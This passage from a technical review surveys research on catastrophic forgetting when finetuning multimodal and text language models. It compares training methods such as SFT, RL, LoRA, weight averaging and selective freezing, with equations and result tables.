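Output bias probably does not explain all of the forgetting. The held-out average did not fully recover, and Zhu and colleagues attribute this to new biases from the medical data, which they did not measure. The number probe is also little help in explaining the loss after training on clock reading, when LLaVA-OneVision's score on scanned documents fell from 87.1% to 68.6%. Rescoring the same answers with a more lenient program, or giving the model examples of the required format, would check for output bias directly. A format bias is still a failure for a user who asks for a description and gets a count.

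### Which layers to train

A language model of this kind keeps a running vector for each token position. Every layer adds two updates to it, and the final vector determines the scores of the possible next tokens:

final vector = starting vector + Σ (attention update + MLP update), summed over the layers.

The attention update brings in information from other positions, such as the image patches relevant to a question. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on each position separately and computes

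W_down( φ(W_gate x) ⊙ (W_up x) ),

where φ is a nonlinear function and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Roughly speaking, W_gate and W_up detect patterns in x, and W_down converts what they detect into a change in the running vector. Zhu and colleagues reasoned that W_down is the easiest place for training to push all outputs towards numbers. They therefore tried freezing it while training the other two matrices, and also tried training only the attention matrices.

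The table shows the results in percentage points. The LLaVA-OneVision columns average three task orders, and the other two models went through one order.

| Part trained | Gain on the current task, LLaVA-OneVision | Held-out change, LLaVA-OneVision | Held-out change, LLaVA-NeXT | Held-out change, Qwen2.5-VL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model | +29.9 | −27.4 | −32.0 | −17.5 |
| Language model | +31.8 | −23.3 | −35.9 | −24.6 |
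| All MLP matrices | +31.1 | −15.7 | −16.3 | −10.9 |
| MLP with W_down frozen | +30.5 | −2.1 | −8.7 | −4.6 |
| Attention matrices | +24.9 | −0.6 | −7.7 | +0.6 |

Freezing W_down kept nearly all of the learning in LLaVA-OneVision and removed most of the forgetting. Training only the attention matrices caused the least forgetting in all three models, but they learned less. In the default order, for example, this method reached 52.6% on clocks, compared with 72.2% when training the MLP with W_down frozen. LLaVA-NeXT still lost about 8 points with either method.

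The number of trained parameters does not explain these differences. The MLP with W_down frozen has 3.8 billion trainable parameters and the image encoder only about 0.4 billion, yet training the image encoder lowered LLaVA-OneVision's score on the held-out benchmarks by 10.8 points. LoRA, which trains small additions to the weight matrices and leaves the original weights fixed, trained 0.5 billion parameters and ended with a held-out average of 72.2%, compared with 76.5% for attention training in the same task order.

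Forgetting also depends on which layers are trained. Most of the change in token scores came from the last four or five of the language model's 28 layers. Training only the first 23 layers taught the model about as much as training all 28, with much less forgetting, while training only the last five taught it little. This agrees with the output-shift explanation, because the last layers most directly influence which token comes next.

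There is less evidence that finetuning weakens the model's use of the image. When Zhu and colleagues trained one task at a time, training the image encoder reduced held-out accuracy more than training any other part of the model, by 4.2 points on average and by 11.9 points when the task was clock reading. This suggests that damaged visual features also contribute to the loss, as they do in CLIP.

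LLaVA-NeXT is a more extreme case. When only its encoder and projector were trained and its language model was frozen, the model's held-out average fell from 59.8% to 8.2% after the bird task and 2.3% after the counting task, then rose to 55.0% two tasks later. A reversible collapse therefore does not require any change to the language model's MLP layers. Here, the changed image vectors must have disrupted a language model whose weights were intact.

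### A model that also generates images

Some newer models, called unified multimodal models, generate both text and images with the same central network, so finetuning them on one kind of output can damage the other. Colasurdo, Slobozhan and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Cross-Modal Forgetting and Transfer in Unified Multimodal Post-Training* by finetuning Janus-Pro-7B with LoRA.

They chose material that the original model handled poorly, because finding no damage after training on familiar material would mean little. For text, they measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well. A perplexity of 10 is equivalent to choosing among ten equally likely tokens. The original model's perplexity was 4.0 times as high on poetry as on ordinary English, 2.3 times as high on Welsh and 1.2 times as high on medical abstracts. The image targets were an anime style and black-and-white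 line sketches.

Colasurdo and colleagues detected no damage from a single finetuning run on four benchmarks of general English, knowledge and image understanding. This held even for Welsh, where perplexity fell from 40.7 to 9.6. Image generation did not measurably change after the text runs either. The only hint of damage was in questions about images, where scores dipped after three of the strongest runs. Each dip was only one or two standard errors, so the researchers treat it as something to investigate rather than a finding.

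They then chained three runs, each continuing from the previous run's adapter (LoRA's trained additions). The first three columns of figures are perplexities, where lower is better, and the last is accuracy on the POPE benchmark, which tests whether a model can tell which objects are in an image.

| After which run | Welsh | Medical abstracts | General English | POPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 40.7 | 12.8 | 13.7 | 87.5% |
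| Chain A: Welsh | 9.6 | 12.1 | 12.2 | 87.0% |
| Chain A: anime images | 4,634 | 140 | 230 | 87.3% |
| Chain A: medical abstracts | 40.8 | 8.7 | 12.1 | 87.3% |
| Chain B: medical abstracts | 40.8 | 8.7 | 11.9 | 86.8% |
| Chain B: anime images | 279,441 | 13,513 | 1,950 | 81.9% |
| Chain B: Welsh | 9.6 | 10.9 | 12.4 | 87.3% |

Training on anime images barely affected the original model's English, but the same training after a text run ruined the model's text output. When Colasurdo and colleagues asked the chain A model to complete an English sentence, it produced only blank space, though it could still draw in the new style. The next text run restored its English, much as the medical questions restored held-out accuracy in LLaVA-OneVision. The models retained recently learned material less well. Chain A ended with no trace of its Welsh training, while chain B kept part of what it had learned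 about medical abstracts.

Colasurdo and colleagues trace the collapse to the training objective. Their loss penalised KL divergence from the original model, but during an image run the penalty applied only to image outputs, even though the run changed weights that text also depends on. In chain A, adding a penalty on text outputs kept the perplexity of general English at 13.5 instead of 230, and the model learned the anime style equally well. Perplexity on Welsh still rose to 169, because the penalty tied the outputs to those of the original model, which had never been good at Welsh. Cutting the learning rate to a fifth reduced the damage to Welsh about sevenfold but did not prevent it.

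These results come from one model. Colasurdo and colleagues repeated only the image runs of the chains with a second random initialisation, and the collapse recurred both times. They found no damage after single runs, but they ran each setting only once, so they could have missed small losses. A developer who tests a model after its first finetuning cannot assume that the same recipe will be safe the second time.

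### Supervised finetuning and reinforcement learning

Zhu and colleagues and Colasurdo and colleagues used only supervised finetuning (SFT), in which the model learns to reproduce given answers. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model generates its own answers and receives a reward for each, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. For an input x, answers y and a model π, the two losses are

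SFT: −E[log π(y|x)], with y taken from the given answers;

RL: −E[A(x, y) log π(y|x)], with y sampled from the model itself.

A(x, y) is the advantage, which is positive when an answer received a higher reward than the model's other answers to the same input. SFT raises the probability of the demonstrated wording, however unusual it is for the model, whereas RL can only raise the probability of answers the model already produces at least occasionally.

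Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) compared the two methods in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, using a card game and a navigation task. In the card game, the model had to combine the values of four playing cards into an arithmetic expression that equals 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the shifted test. In the navigation task, the model followed written directions through city streets. Training used compass directions such as "north", and the shifted test used relative ones such as "left". Both tasks had a text version and an image version, and the image versions allowed visual changes too, such as training on black suits and testing on red ones.

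RL improved accuracy under the changed rules, while SFT reduced it. SFT was still useful because it taught the model the output format before RL began. The tests used shifted versions of the training task, so they measure out-of-distribution robustness rather than the loss of unrelated abilities.

*RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025) complicates the contrast between SFT and RL in the title of Chu and colleagues' paper. Out-of-distribution accuracy rose early in SFT and declined as SFT continued. Subsequent RL mostly restored the accuracy lost later in SFT, but could not do so when SFT had gone on too long. A comparison of the two methods therefore depends on which SFT checkpoint it uses, because an early one may already have most of the robustness that RL would otherwise have to recover.

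### KL divergence as a predictor of forgetting

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) measured how learning a new task affects unrelated abilities. They used RL or SFT to train Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a text-only language model, on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools, then tested it on six other benchmarks, including general knowledge, instruction following and programming. Because training harder causes more forgetting with any method, they ran dozens of settings and compared each method's best trade-offs between new learning and retention. RL improved performance on the new task with almost no loss elsewhere, even without a penalty for moving away from the original model. SFT reached similar accuracy only by losing other abilities, most steeply in mathematics.

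They looked for a quantity that would predict forgetting regardless of the method. The best candidate was the KL divergence of the finetuned model π from the original model π₀, measured only on inputs from the new task:

E[KL(π₀‖π)], averaged over new-task inputs.

If this held generally, a developer could estimate the damage without testing every ability the model might lose.

Much of the evidence comes from a small three-layer network. Shenfeld and colleagues pretrained it on pictures of digits and clothing, then finetuned it to tell even digits from odd ones and measured how well it still recognised clothing. The network could label an even digit with any even digit, and an odd digit with any odd one, so many different output distributions were perfectly accurate. One SFT dataset labelled all even digits 0 and all odd digits 1, while another used two labels for the even digits and two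 for the odd.

In the small network, a quadratic curve in the KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96), and SFT and RL fell on the same curve. The reverse divergence, KL(π‖π₀), did nearly as well, with an R² of 0.93. Measures of weight change reached only 0.34 to 0.58, and changes in the internal features about 0.5. In the language models, the KL curve fit less well, with an R² of 0.71.

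Two further tests support a causal reading. In the digit task, Shenfeld and colleagues could calculate the correct labels closest to the original model's predictions, and SFT on those labels caused less forgetting than RL. In the second test, SFT on answers from an RL-trained model matched RL's balance between learning and forgetting, so the target distribution mattered more than the training algorithm.

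SFT on the chemistry questions produced the trade-off in text-only Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, so increasing model size did not remove it.

The only multimodal model in *RL's Razor* was OpenVLA-7B, a robot policy trained in simulation to pick up a can and then tested on opening and closing drawers. RL retained more prior ability there too. But the two R² values come from the digit network and the text-only models, so the prediction's accuracy is unknown for models that take an image as input and answer in text.

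RL also changed internal features less than SFT did. On unrelated Wikipedia paragraphs, the similarity between a text model's features before and after training was 0.94 for RL and 0.56 for SFT, where 1 means unchanged. A change in output format alone would not obviously produce this difference, which is another reason to doubt that all forgetting is a shift in answer style.

### Why a model's own samples keep the divergence small

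Suppose a model gives probability 0.5 to a wrong answer and 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05 to three correct wordings of the right one. If RL rewards all correct answers equally, it favours discarding the wrong answer and rescaling the rest to 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. This distribution's divergence from the original is log(1/0.5), or about 0.69. An SFT dataset that always uses the third wording is just as correct, but matching it takes a divergence of log(1/0.05), or about 3.0.

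Shenfeld and colleagues prove that the rescaled distribution is always the closest correct one. Let p be the original distribution, S the set of correct answers and q any distribution over S. Then

KL(q‖p) = KL(q‖p(·|S)) − log p(S),

where p(·|S) is p after discarding the wrong answers and rescaling. The last term does not depend on q, so the divergence is smallest when q equals p(·|S).

RL approaches this target in small steps, sampling again from the updated model each time. Shenfeld and colleagues show that, with rewards of 0 or 1 and a sufficiently simple family of models, this process ends at the perfectly accurate model with the smallest KL(π‖π₀). Neural networks do not generally meet these conditions, so the theorem explains why RL tends towards such a model but does not guarantee that it will reach one. The best predictor of forgetting was also the reverse divergence, KL(π₀‖π), though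 the two were almost equally good predictors in the digit network.

RL trains on the model's own samples and also lowers the probability of wrong answers. An experiment on the chemistry questions tested these two features separately. RL that learned only from correct samples retained about as much as full RL, while an offline method that trained on correct and incorrect answers from other sources behaved like SFT. The benefit therefore came from training on the model's own samples.

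### Where the KL explanation is incomplete

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) confirmed the main comparison in other text-only models. They trained Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on instruction following, general knowledge or arithmetic puzzles. RL generally caused less forgetting, and removing its KL penalty made little difference except in Llama models trained on instruction following.

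One of their results is harder to fit with *RL's Razor*. In a variant called Self-SFT, they trained on answers generated by the original model, keeping only the correct ones. By the proof above, of all the distributions that give only correct answers, these answers follow the one closest to the original model. Yet Self-SFT forgot much more than RL at a similar gain on the target task.

A likely reason is that the model trains repeatedly on a fixed, finite set of samples rather than on the full distribution. It can come to favour the particular answers in that set, which moves it further than it would move in the ideal calculation. Chen and colleagues' other results are consistent with this. A lower learning rate reduced forgetting but did not reach the same target accuracy, while generating new answers at the start of each epoch substantially reduced forgetting. Generating answers once per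 epoch would take less compute than full RL, where the model generates them throughout training.

Chen and colleagues also studied a simplified model of forgetting in which they could choose the shape of the distributions. The desired distribution π* had two peaks, one for old knowledge and one for the new task. They compared minimising KL(π*‖π), which corresponds to SFT, with minimising KL(π‖π*), which corresponds to RL. (Both measure distance from the desired distribution, whereas *RL's Razor* measures distance from the original model.)

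When the trained distribution had only one peak, RL forgot slightly more than SFT. RL lost 0.70 of its overlap with the old peak, and SFT lost 0.64. With two peaks, SFT lost 0.12 and RL almost nothing, because RL could move the second peak to the new task and leave the first in place. RL's advantage in this model therefore depends on having a second peak to move. Chen and colleagues argue that large language models are more like the two-peak case. This is plausible, but the simulation cannot test it.

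Shenfeld and colleagues say they cannot explain why a larger divergence on a new task harms old ones. Liang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics*, offer a mechanism for a linear classifier with two possible meanings, each of which has several equally correct wordings. Each wording's score is the sum of a meaning part and a style part, and the classifier outputs the wording with the highest score.

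Suppose the correct answer to an old input is "no", which has a meaning score of 1.0, while "yes" has 0.8. Training on answers from a new teacher who nearly always words "yes" the same way may add 0.4 to that wording's style score. If the teacher varies the wording of "no", the best "no" wording may gain only 0.1. The classifier then outputs "yes", because its total score is 1.2 against 1.1 for "no", even though every example it trained on was correct.

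In the theory, one SFT step from a classifier with no style preference shifts the style weights of wording a by an average of

(η/2)(ρ(a) − 1/M)μ

in directions that have no bearing on which meaning is correct. Here η is the learning rate, ρ(a) is how often the teacher uses wording a for its meaning, M is the number of wordings per meaning, and μ is the average input of the new task. The shift vanishes if the teacher uses all wordings equally often or if the average input is zero. RL with exact gradients produces no such shift, because it rewards all correct wordings alike.

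Liang and colleagues prove that SFT then makes errors on both the old and the new task over a limited stretch of training, while RL makes none. The proof assumes a classifier that starts with perfect accuracy and no preference among wordings. Pretrained language models have strong preferences from the start, so the proof shows that style alone can cause forgetting but leaves open how much forgetting it causes in practice. The proof also helps explain why two correct sets of labels led to different amounts of forgetting in the digit experiment. A counting dataset whose answers all follow one pattern seems a good place to look for the same effect in a multimodal model.

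The collapse in Janus-Pro raises a different difficulty for the KL rule. During the image runs, Colasurdo and colleagues penalised divergence on the new task's outputs, but the model still lost its text ability. They did not report how large the divergence was, so this does not refute the rule. But because image and text outputs depend on the same weights, training on images can damage text without a matching change in the image outputs. For a model with more than one kind of output, measuring divergence only on the new task could therefore miss the damage that a developer wants to predict.

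## Keeping weights near the pretrained model

Keeping the weights close to their pretrained values can limit how much finetuning changes a model's behaviour. If no weight moves, the model behaves as before on every input, including untested ones. Methods of this kind assume that a model with weights near the pretrained ones will also behave similarly. Most of them need no data from the tasks they are meant to protect.

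### A penalty on distance

L2-SP (SP stands for "starting point") adds the squared distance from the pretrained weights θ₀ to the training loss:

L(θ) = L_task(θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θ₀‖².

The gradient of the penalty is λ(θ − θ₀), so each training step pulls every weight back towards its pretrained value, and the pull grows with the distance.

Ordinary weight decay penalises ‖θ‖² instead and pulls weights towards zero. Suppose a weight starts at 2.0 and finetuning moves it to 2.1. With λ = 0.1, weight decay pulls it towards zero with a strength of 0.21, while L2-SP pulls it towards 2.0 with a strength of 0.01. If a weight doesn't affect the loss on the new task, weight decay gradually shrinks it towards zero, while L2-SP keeps it at its pretrained value.

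L2-SP needs a second copy of the weights in memory and a good value of λ. In *Directional Gradient Projection for Robust Fine-Tuning of Foundation Models*, Huang, Tian and colleagues (2025) note that λ is hard to tune because plausible values span a wide range. A small λ gives little protection, and a large one stops the model from learning the task. When Wortsman and colleagues finetuned a CLIP ViT-B/16 on ImageNet with different values of λ, none gave as good a trade-off between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy under distribution shift as averaging weights did.

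### Freezing and LoRA as hard constraints

Freezing keeps some weights at exactly their pretrained values and trains the rest. It also saves memory, because the optimiser stores nothing for frozen weights. Linear probing, which freezes the whole encoder, did well under distribution shift in experiments by Kumar and colleagues, but worse than direct finetuning in those by Huang and colleagues. Huang and colleagues finetuned a CLIP ViT-Base on photographs from DomainNet and tested it on sketches, paintings, infographics and clip art. Linear probing averaged 42.0% on these, against 49.8% for direct finetuning. Kumar and colleagues had trained on DomainNet's sketches instead, which may explain part of the difference.

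Freezing the pretrained weights also did worse in PaliGemma, a 3-billion-parameter multimodal language model from Google. After training on questions about photographs, linear probing averaged 55.0% on nine shifted question sets, against 62.6% for LoRA finetuning. The pretrained model scored only 37.2%, so there was a lot of room for improvement, and training only a new last layer could not achieve all of it.

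LoRA's addition to a pretrained matrix W₀ is the product of two thin matrices, B and A:

W = W₀ + BA.

If W₀ is 4,096 × 4,096, it contains about 16.8 million weights. With a rank of 8, B is 4,096 × 8 and A is 8 × 4,096, so together they have 65,536 trainable weights, about 0.4% of the number in W₀. After training, the developer can add BA to W₀, so the model runs as fast as before.

LoRA's rank limits the directions in which W can change but not the size of the change, since B and A can grow. LoRA therefore does not guarantee that a model stays close to its starting point, and Janus-Pro's text output collapsed when the model was finetuned with LoRA.

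Huang and colleagues note that L2-SP and ordinary weight decay coincide under LoRA. When LoRA's added weights are zero, the model is the pretrained one, so pulling those weights towards zero pulls the model back towards θ₀. AdamW, a common optimiser, includes weight decay, so many LoRA runs already have a penalty of this kind. The match is not exact, because the decay shrinks the matrices A and B separately rather than their product.

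### Projecting the task gradient

A developer can also limit the distance directly, by minimising L_task(θ) subject to ‖θ − θ₀‖² ≤ γ. TPGM and its faster successor FTP learn a separate limit for each layer and move the weights back whenever a training step crosses it. Huang and colleagues object that these methods require a lot of computation, often constrain the model too much and ignore the direction of each step, which their own method, DiGraP, uses.

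For each layer, DiGraP computes the task gradient g₁ and the displacement g₂ = θ − θ₀. Gradient descent moves the weights along −g₁, and the way back to the pretrained weights is −g₂. If the angle between these two directions is 90° or less, g₁·g₂ is zero or positive. A small step then does not take the layer further from θ₀, and DiGraP leaves the gradient unchanged. At a larger angle, it removes part of the outward movement:

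g = g₁ − ω (g₁·g₂ / ‖g₂‖²) g₂, with ω between 0 and 1.

In a layer with two weights, for example, g₂ might be (2, 0) and g₁ might be (−3, 4). Their dot product is −6, so the ordinary step, along (3, −4), would move the first weight further from its pretrained value. The part of g₁ along g₂ is (−3, 0). With ω = 0.5, DiGraP removes half of it, and the step follows (1.5, −4). With ω = 1, DiGraP removes all of it, and the step follows (0, −4), which keeps the first weight fixed without changing the second weight's update.

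The formula is equivalent to L2-SP with λ = −ω g₁·g₂/‖g₂‖², except that each layer gets a new λ at every step. In the example with ω = 0.5, λ is 0.75. DiGraP also learns ω during training, starting from zero because the weights have to move away from θ₀ early on for the model to learn anything. At each later step, ω rises if the gradient on the new batch indicates that a stronger pull at the previous step would have lowered the loss. The developer sets only the learning rate of ω.

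The table gives percentage accuracy on the finetuning distribution, then mean accuracy on shifted data. Huang and colleagues finetuned PaliGemma with LoRA, once on DomainNet photographs with the question "What is in the image?" and once on VQAv2, a large set of questions about photographs.

| Method | ResNet-50, DomainNet | CLIP ViT-Base, DomainNet | PaliGemma, DomainNet | PaliGemma, VQAv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
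| No finetuning | no figure | no figure | 64.1 / 33.8 | 54.4 / 37.2 |
| Direct finetuning | 82.0 / 34.5 | 86.5 / 49.8 | 92.6 / 59.6 | 86.3 / 62.6 |
| L2-SP | 81.5 / 36.2 | 86.4 / 49.9 | as direct finetuning | as direct finetuning |
| FTP | 82.2 / 37.6 | 86.7 / 49.6 | 87.5 / 58.6 | 81.8 / 62.2 |
| DiGraP | 82.2 / 38.0 | 86.2 / 51.3 | 92.7 / 61.2 | 87.4 / 63.5 |

DiGraP had the best average under shift in all four tests, but its lead over direct finetuning was only 0.9 to 3.5 points, and the results include no measure of variation between runs. With CLIP, accuracy rose from 45.9% to 51.3% on sketches but fell from 58.9% to 57.3% on paintings. The learning rate of ω made little difference to the VQAv2 model's average under shift, which stayed between 62.8% and 63.5%, though the low end is barely above direct finetuning.

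In these two tests, direct finetuning greatly improved PaliGemma on shifted data, so there was no overall damage to prevent. Huang and colleagues suggest that finetuning PaliGemma on questions keeps the structure and loss used in pretraining, whereas finetuning CLIP as a classifier removes the text encoder and changes the loss.

FTP's tighter limits gave it one clear advantage, on the three question sets least like VQAv2, which involve text in images, poor-quality user photographs and outside knowledge. It averaged 42.0% on these sets, against 38.8% for DiGraP and 37.8% for direct finetuning. The pretrained model scored only 20.1% on them, so FTP did more than preserve an existing skill. Huang and colleagues do not explain this result. On VQAv2 itself, FTP scored 4.5 points lower than direct finetuning.

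### Averaging the pretrained and finetuned weights

Wortsman and colleagues let finetuning run without any constraint and then average each weight with its pretrained value. If θ₁ is the finetuned model, their method, WiSE-FT, uses

θ = (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁.

An α of 0 gives the pretrained model, and an α of 1 gives the finetuned one. The method adds no computation to training or to running the model, and trying another α requires no new training. It needs a pretrained model that can already do the task in some form, such as a CLIP model with a head made of caption embeddings.

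When finetuning changes only the head, averaging the weights is the same as averaging the outputs. Write g(x) for the frozen features of an image and W₀ and W₁ for the two heads. Then

g(x)ᵀ[(1 − α)W₀ + αW₁] = (1 − α)g(x)ᵀW₀ + αg(x)ᵀW₁.

This equality fails for a whole network, and averaging the weights of two networks trained from different random initial weights usually gives a network that does no better than chance. To see how this can happen, let f(x) = v₁·max(0, w₁x) + v₂·max(0, w₂x). With w = (1, −1) and v = (1, −1), the network computes f(x) = x. Swapping its two hidden units gives w = (−1, 1) and v = (−1, 1), and the network still computes f(x) = x. Averaging the two networks' weights gives all zeros, so the averaged network outputs 0 for every input.

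Finetuning starts from the pretrained weights, so hidden units are unlikely to swap roles. If the weights move little enough for the outputs to change almost linearly with them, as the tangent kernel analysis of Tomihari and Sato assumes, then averaging weights approximately averages outputs even in a deep network. Wortsman and colleagues compared the two kinds of averaging after finetuning the whole image encoder. Both gave a good balance of accuracies, but averaging outputs took twice the computation because both models had to run. On ImageNet and its five shifted sets, the weight-averaged model's accuracy was always at least the weighted mean of the two models' accuracies. Wortsman and colleagues consider the reason an open question.

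An average can beat both models if they make different mistakes and each is more confident where it is right. Suppose the pretrained model scores a sketch 3 for "lemon" and 0 for "tennis ball", while the finetuned model gives 1 and 2. The averages are 2 and 1, so the more confident model's answer wins. Wortsman and colleagues found this pattern when they finetuned only the head. The finetuned model had larger margins between its top two scores on ImageNet, and the pretrained model had larger margins under shift. The pretrained model won more of the disagreements on most of the shifted sets, but not on ImageNet-V2, a close remake of ImageNet.

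The table gives percentage accuracy on ImageNet, then mean accuracy on the five shifted sets, after finetuning the whole image encoder. ALIGN and BASIC are Google models similar to CLIP, and the ViT-H was trained on labelled photographs instead of captioned ones.

| Model | Pretrained | Finetuned | WiSE-FT, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 68.3 / 58.1 | 81.3 / 53.8 | 81.7 / 63.0 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 76.6 / 73.4 | 86.2 / 68.6 | 86.8 / 76.9 |
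| ALIGN | 76.4 / 74.6 | 88.2 / 75.0 | 86.3 / 78.4 |
| ViT-H | 72.9 / 65.3 | 85.4 / 69.8 | 82.9 / 72.1 |
| BASIC-M | 81.4 / 74.5 | 86.2 / 73.2 | 85.6 / 77.3 |
| BASIC-L | 85.6 / 84.1 | 87.5 / 76.3 | 87.9 / 83.4 |

For both CLIP models, averaging recovered the accuracy lost under distribution shift during finetuning and slightly improved ImageNet accuracy. On ImageNet-A, where finetuning had reduced accuracy the most, the larger model reached 79.9%, above its pretrained accuracy.

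An even mix is not always best. It lowered ImageNet accuracy by 1.9 points for ALIGN and 2.5 for the ViT-H. An α of 0.8 nearly removed that loss in both models while keeping a gain of about two points under shift. For BASIC-L, the average did slightly worse under shift than the pretrained model. The shortfall was larger on YTBB-Robust, which tests whether predictions survive small changes between video frames. Finetuning only the head lowered accuracy there from 95.8% to 66.5%, and averaging raised it to 89.7%.

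In Huang and colleagues' VQAv2 test, WiSE-FT scored 71.4% in distribution and 53.5% under shift, far below direct finetuning's 86.3% and 62.6%. They conclude that averaging works only when the pretrained model is already strong. Two of Wortsman and colleagues' results count against this as a general rule. The pretrained CLIP model scored below 30% on both satellite images and wildlife camera photographs, but averaging its weights equally with the finetuned model's still improved on the finetuned model under shift, by 3.5 and 6.2 points respectively.

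PaliGemma's averaged model beat the midpoint between its pretrained and finetuned scores, which is 70.4% in distribution and 49.9% under shift. If Huang and colleagues used an even mix, the property that Wortsman and colleagues observed still held, but the pretrained model was too weak for the average to match the finetuned one. A larger α might have lost less.

Averaging can also take place during training. A moving average that starts at θ₀ and follows

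μ ← βμ + (1 − β)θ

after every step still contains a fraction β^T of the pretrained weights after T steps. In Wortsman and colleagues' tests, models produced this way had nearly the same trade-offs as WiSE-FT.

### Model-Dowser

An even average moves every weight back by the same fraction, and L2-SP applies the same λ to all of them. In *Model-Dowser*, Hwang, Nguyen and Kim (2026) instead freeze the weights that most affect the output of a multimodal language model. They start from the effect of changing a single weight. Let W_ij connect input j to neuron i, let h_j be the value of that input, and let J_i be the rate at which the model's output f changes with the neuron's total input. For a small change ΔW_ij,

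‖Δf‖ ≈ ‖J_i‖ · |ΔW_ij| · |h_j|.

Nobody knows before training how far each weight will move, so Hwang and colleagues substitute the weight's current size and define its importance as

S_ij = ‖J_i‖ · |W_ij| · |h_j|.

Two weights of 0.5 can therefore have very different scores. One with an input of 2 and a sensitivity of 3 has a score of 3.0, while one with an input of 0.1 and a sensitivity of 1 has a score of 0.05. Using |W_ij| in place of the actual change is a guess, since large weights do not necessarily change more in training than small ones.

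The scoring needs no data because the model generates its own 64 prompts from random tokens. A forward pass on each prompt gives the inputs h_j. Computing every J_i exactly would take one backward pass per output dimension, so Hwang and colleagues instead multiply the output values by random signs, add them up and take the gradient of the sum. The square of this gradient equals ‖J_i‖² on average, and eight sets of signs per prompt give a usable estimate. The resulting ranking had a correlation of 0.89 with one based on real questions. Within each layer, the method then freezes the 90% of weights with the highest scores and finetunes the rest. The fixed mask adds almost no memory to ordinary finetuning.

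Hwang and colleagues finetuned LLaVA-1.5-7B and NVILA-Lite-2B on image captioning (COCO and Flickr30k), on naming the objects in ImageNet-R, and on IconQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about diagrams. They used 10,000 examples per run and, for the results below, trained the last 20 layers of the language model. The table gives the average score on six other benchmarks, then the score on the new task. The captioning score can exceed 100. SPIDER is an earlier method that selects weights during training based on their accumulated gradients.

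| Model and task | Other benchmarks before finetuning | Direct finetuning | SPIDER | Model-Dowser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVILA, ImageNet-R | 62.3 | 21.7 / 92.3 | 45.1 / 91.9 | 58.8 / 90.3 |
| NVILA, IconQA | 62.3 | 23.1 / 95.0 | 40.2 / 93.7 | 64.8 / 92.0 |
| LLaVA, ImageNet-R | 61.0 | 29.2 / 89.7 | 48.4 / 89.3 | 57.4 / 88.8 |
| LLaVA, COCO captions | 61.0 | 57.3 / 100.0 | 59.2 / 103.1 | 59.1 / 123.6 |

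Model-Dowser retained most of the earlier ability while losing at most three points on the new task, and on COCO captions it learned the new task better. Its lead over SPIDER is hard to interpret because SPIDER updated half of the weights, while Model-Dowser updated a tenth.

The IconQA result looks like the kind of format failure Zhu and colleagues described. After direct finetuning, NVILA scored 0.0% on questions about text in images, 0.1% on questions that need outside knowledge and 0.0% on questions about everyday scenes. On MMBench, which is multiple-choice like IconQA, it kept its score of 78%. Some of what Model-Dowser protected was probably the model's tendency to answer each question in the right format.

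Hwang and colleagues also tested how much the scores matter by choosing the trainable weights at random. They finetuned NVILA on ImageNet-R across all 28 layers and measured its average on the other benchmarks. The average was 13.8% after direct finetuning, 54.5% after training a random 10% of the weights, and 56.6% after training the 10% with the lowest scores. Nearly all of the protection therefore came from training few weights. The scores mattered more when half of the weights were trainable, where training the lowest-scoring half gave an average of 47.5%, compared with 39.2% for a random half.

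### Curvature-Guided Mixing

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Curvature-Guided Mixing for MLLM Adaptation*, combine a selective rule with averaging after training. For every weight they estimate two curvatures, which measure how sharply a loss rises when the weight moves away from its best value. The curvature h_pt refers to the loss on pretraining tasks around the pretrained weight w_pt, and h_ft to the loss on the new task around the finetuned weight w_ft. They look for the weight w that minimises the combined damage,

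½h_ft(w − w_ft)² + (κ/2)h_pt(w − w_pt)²,

where κ sets the importance of the old tasks. Setting the derivative to zero gives a mixture with a share m of the pretrained weight and 1 − m of the finetuned one:

m = κh_pt / (h_ft + κh_pt).

If the old loss is four times as sharply curved as the new one and κ = 1, the mixed weight is 80% pretrained. With κ = 0.1, near the values that worked best in the experiments, it is about 29% pretrained. If the ratio of the two curvatures were the same for all weights, the rule would reduce to WiSE-FT.

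The derivation assumes that both models sit at a minimum of their losses, that the losses are quadratic between them and that weights do not interact. The last assumption is strong for a neural network, but without it the method would have to store a curvature for every pair of weights. Yang and colleagues estimate each curvature from squared gradients, which slowed finetuning by about 8%. To estimate h_pt, they need a few examples of each old task (eight in their experiments), so unlike Model-Dowser, the method is not data-free.

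A sparse variant returns some weights fully to their pretrained values and leaves the others as finetuned. It ranks them by

c = ½(h_ft − κh_pt)(w_pt − w_ft)²

and reverts those with the lowest values, which matter much to the old tasks and little to the new one.

Yang and colleagues finetuned the last 12 layers of LLaVA-1.5-7B's language model on OKVQA, a set of questions that need outside knowledge. Its OKVQA score rose from 52.8% to 58.0%, but its average on eight other benchmarks fell from 66.1% to 50.4%. The mixture scored 59.8% on OKVQA and 64.2% on the other benchmarks, and the sparse variant scored 60.2% and 65.7%. When the models were finetuned on Flickr30k captions instead, the sparse variant raised the average on the other benchmarks from 53.6% to 61.3% in LLaVA and from 68.1% to 73.3% in Qwen-2.5VL-3B, though its captions were slightly worse than those from direct finetuning.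 In Qwen, reverting 10% of the trained weights preserved earlier abilities about as well as reverting 90%, so a small share of the weights accounted for most of the forgetting.

Most of the benefit came from the curvature on the old tasks. When Yang and colleagues ranked the weights without h_ft, the harmonic mean of old and new performance on OKVQA fell only from 62.8 to 61.7, whereas ranking by the size of the change alone lowered it to 54.0. But that last ranking reverted the weights that had moved least, which hardly brings the model closer to θ₀. Reverting the weights that had moved most would have better tested whether curvature improves on distance alone.

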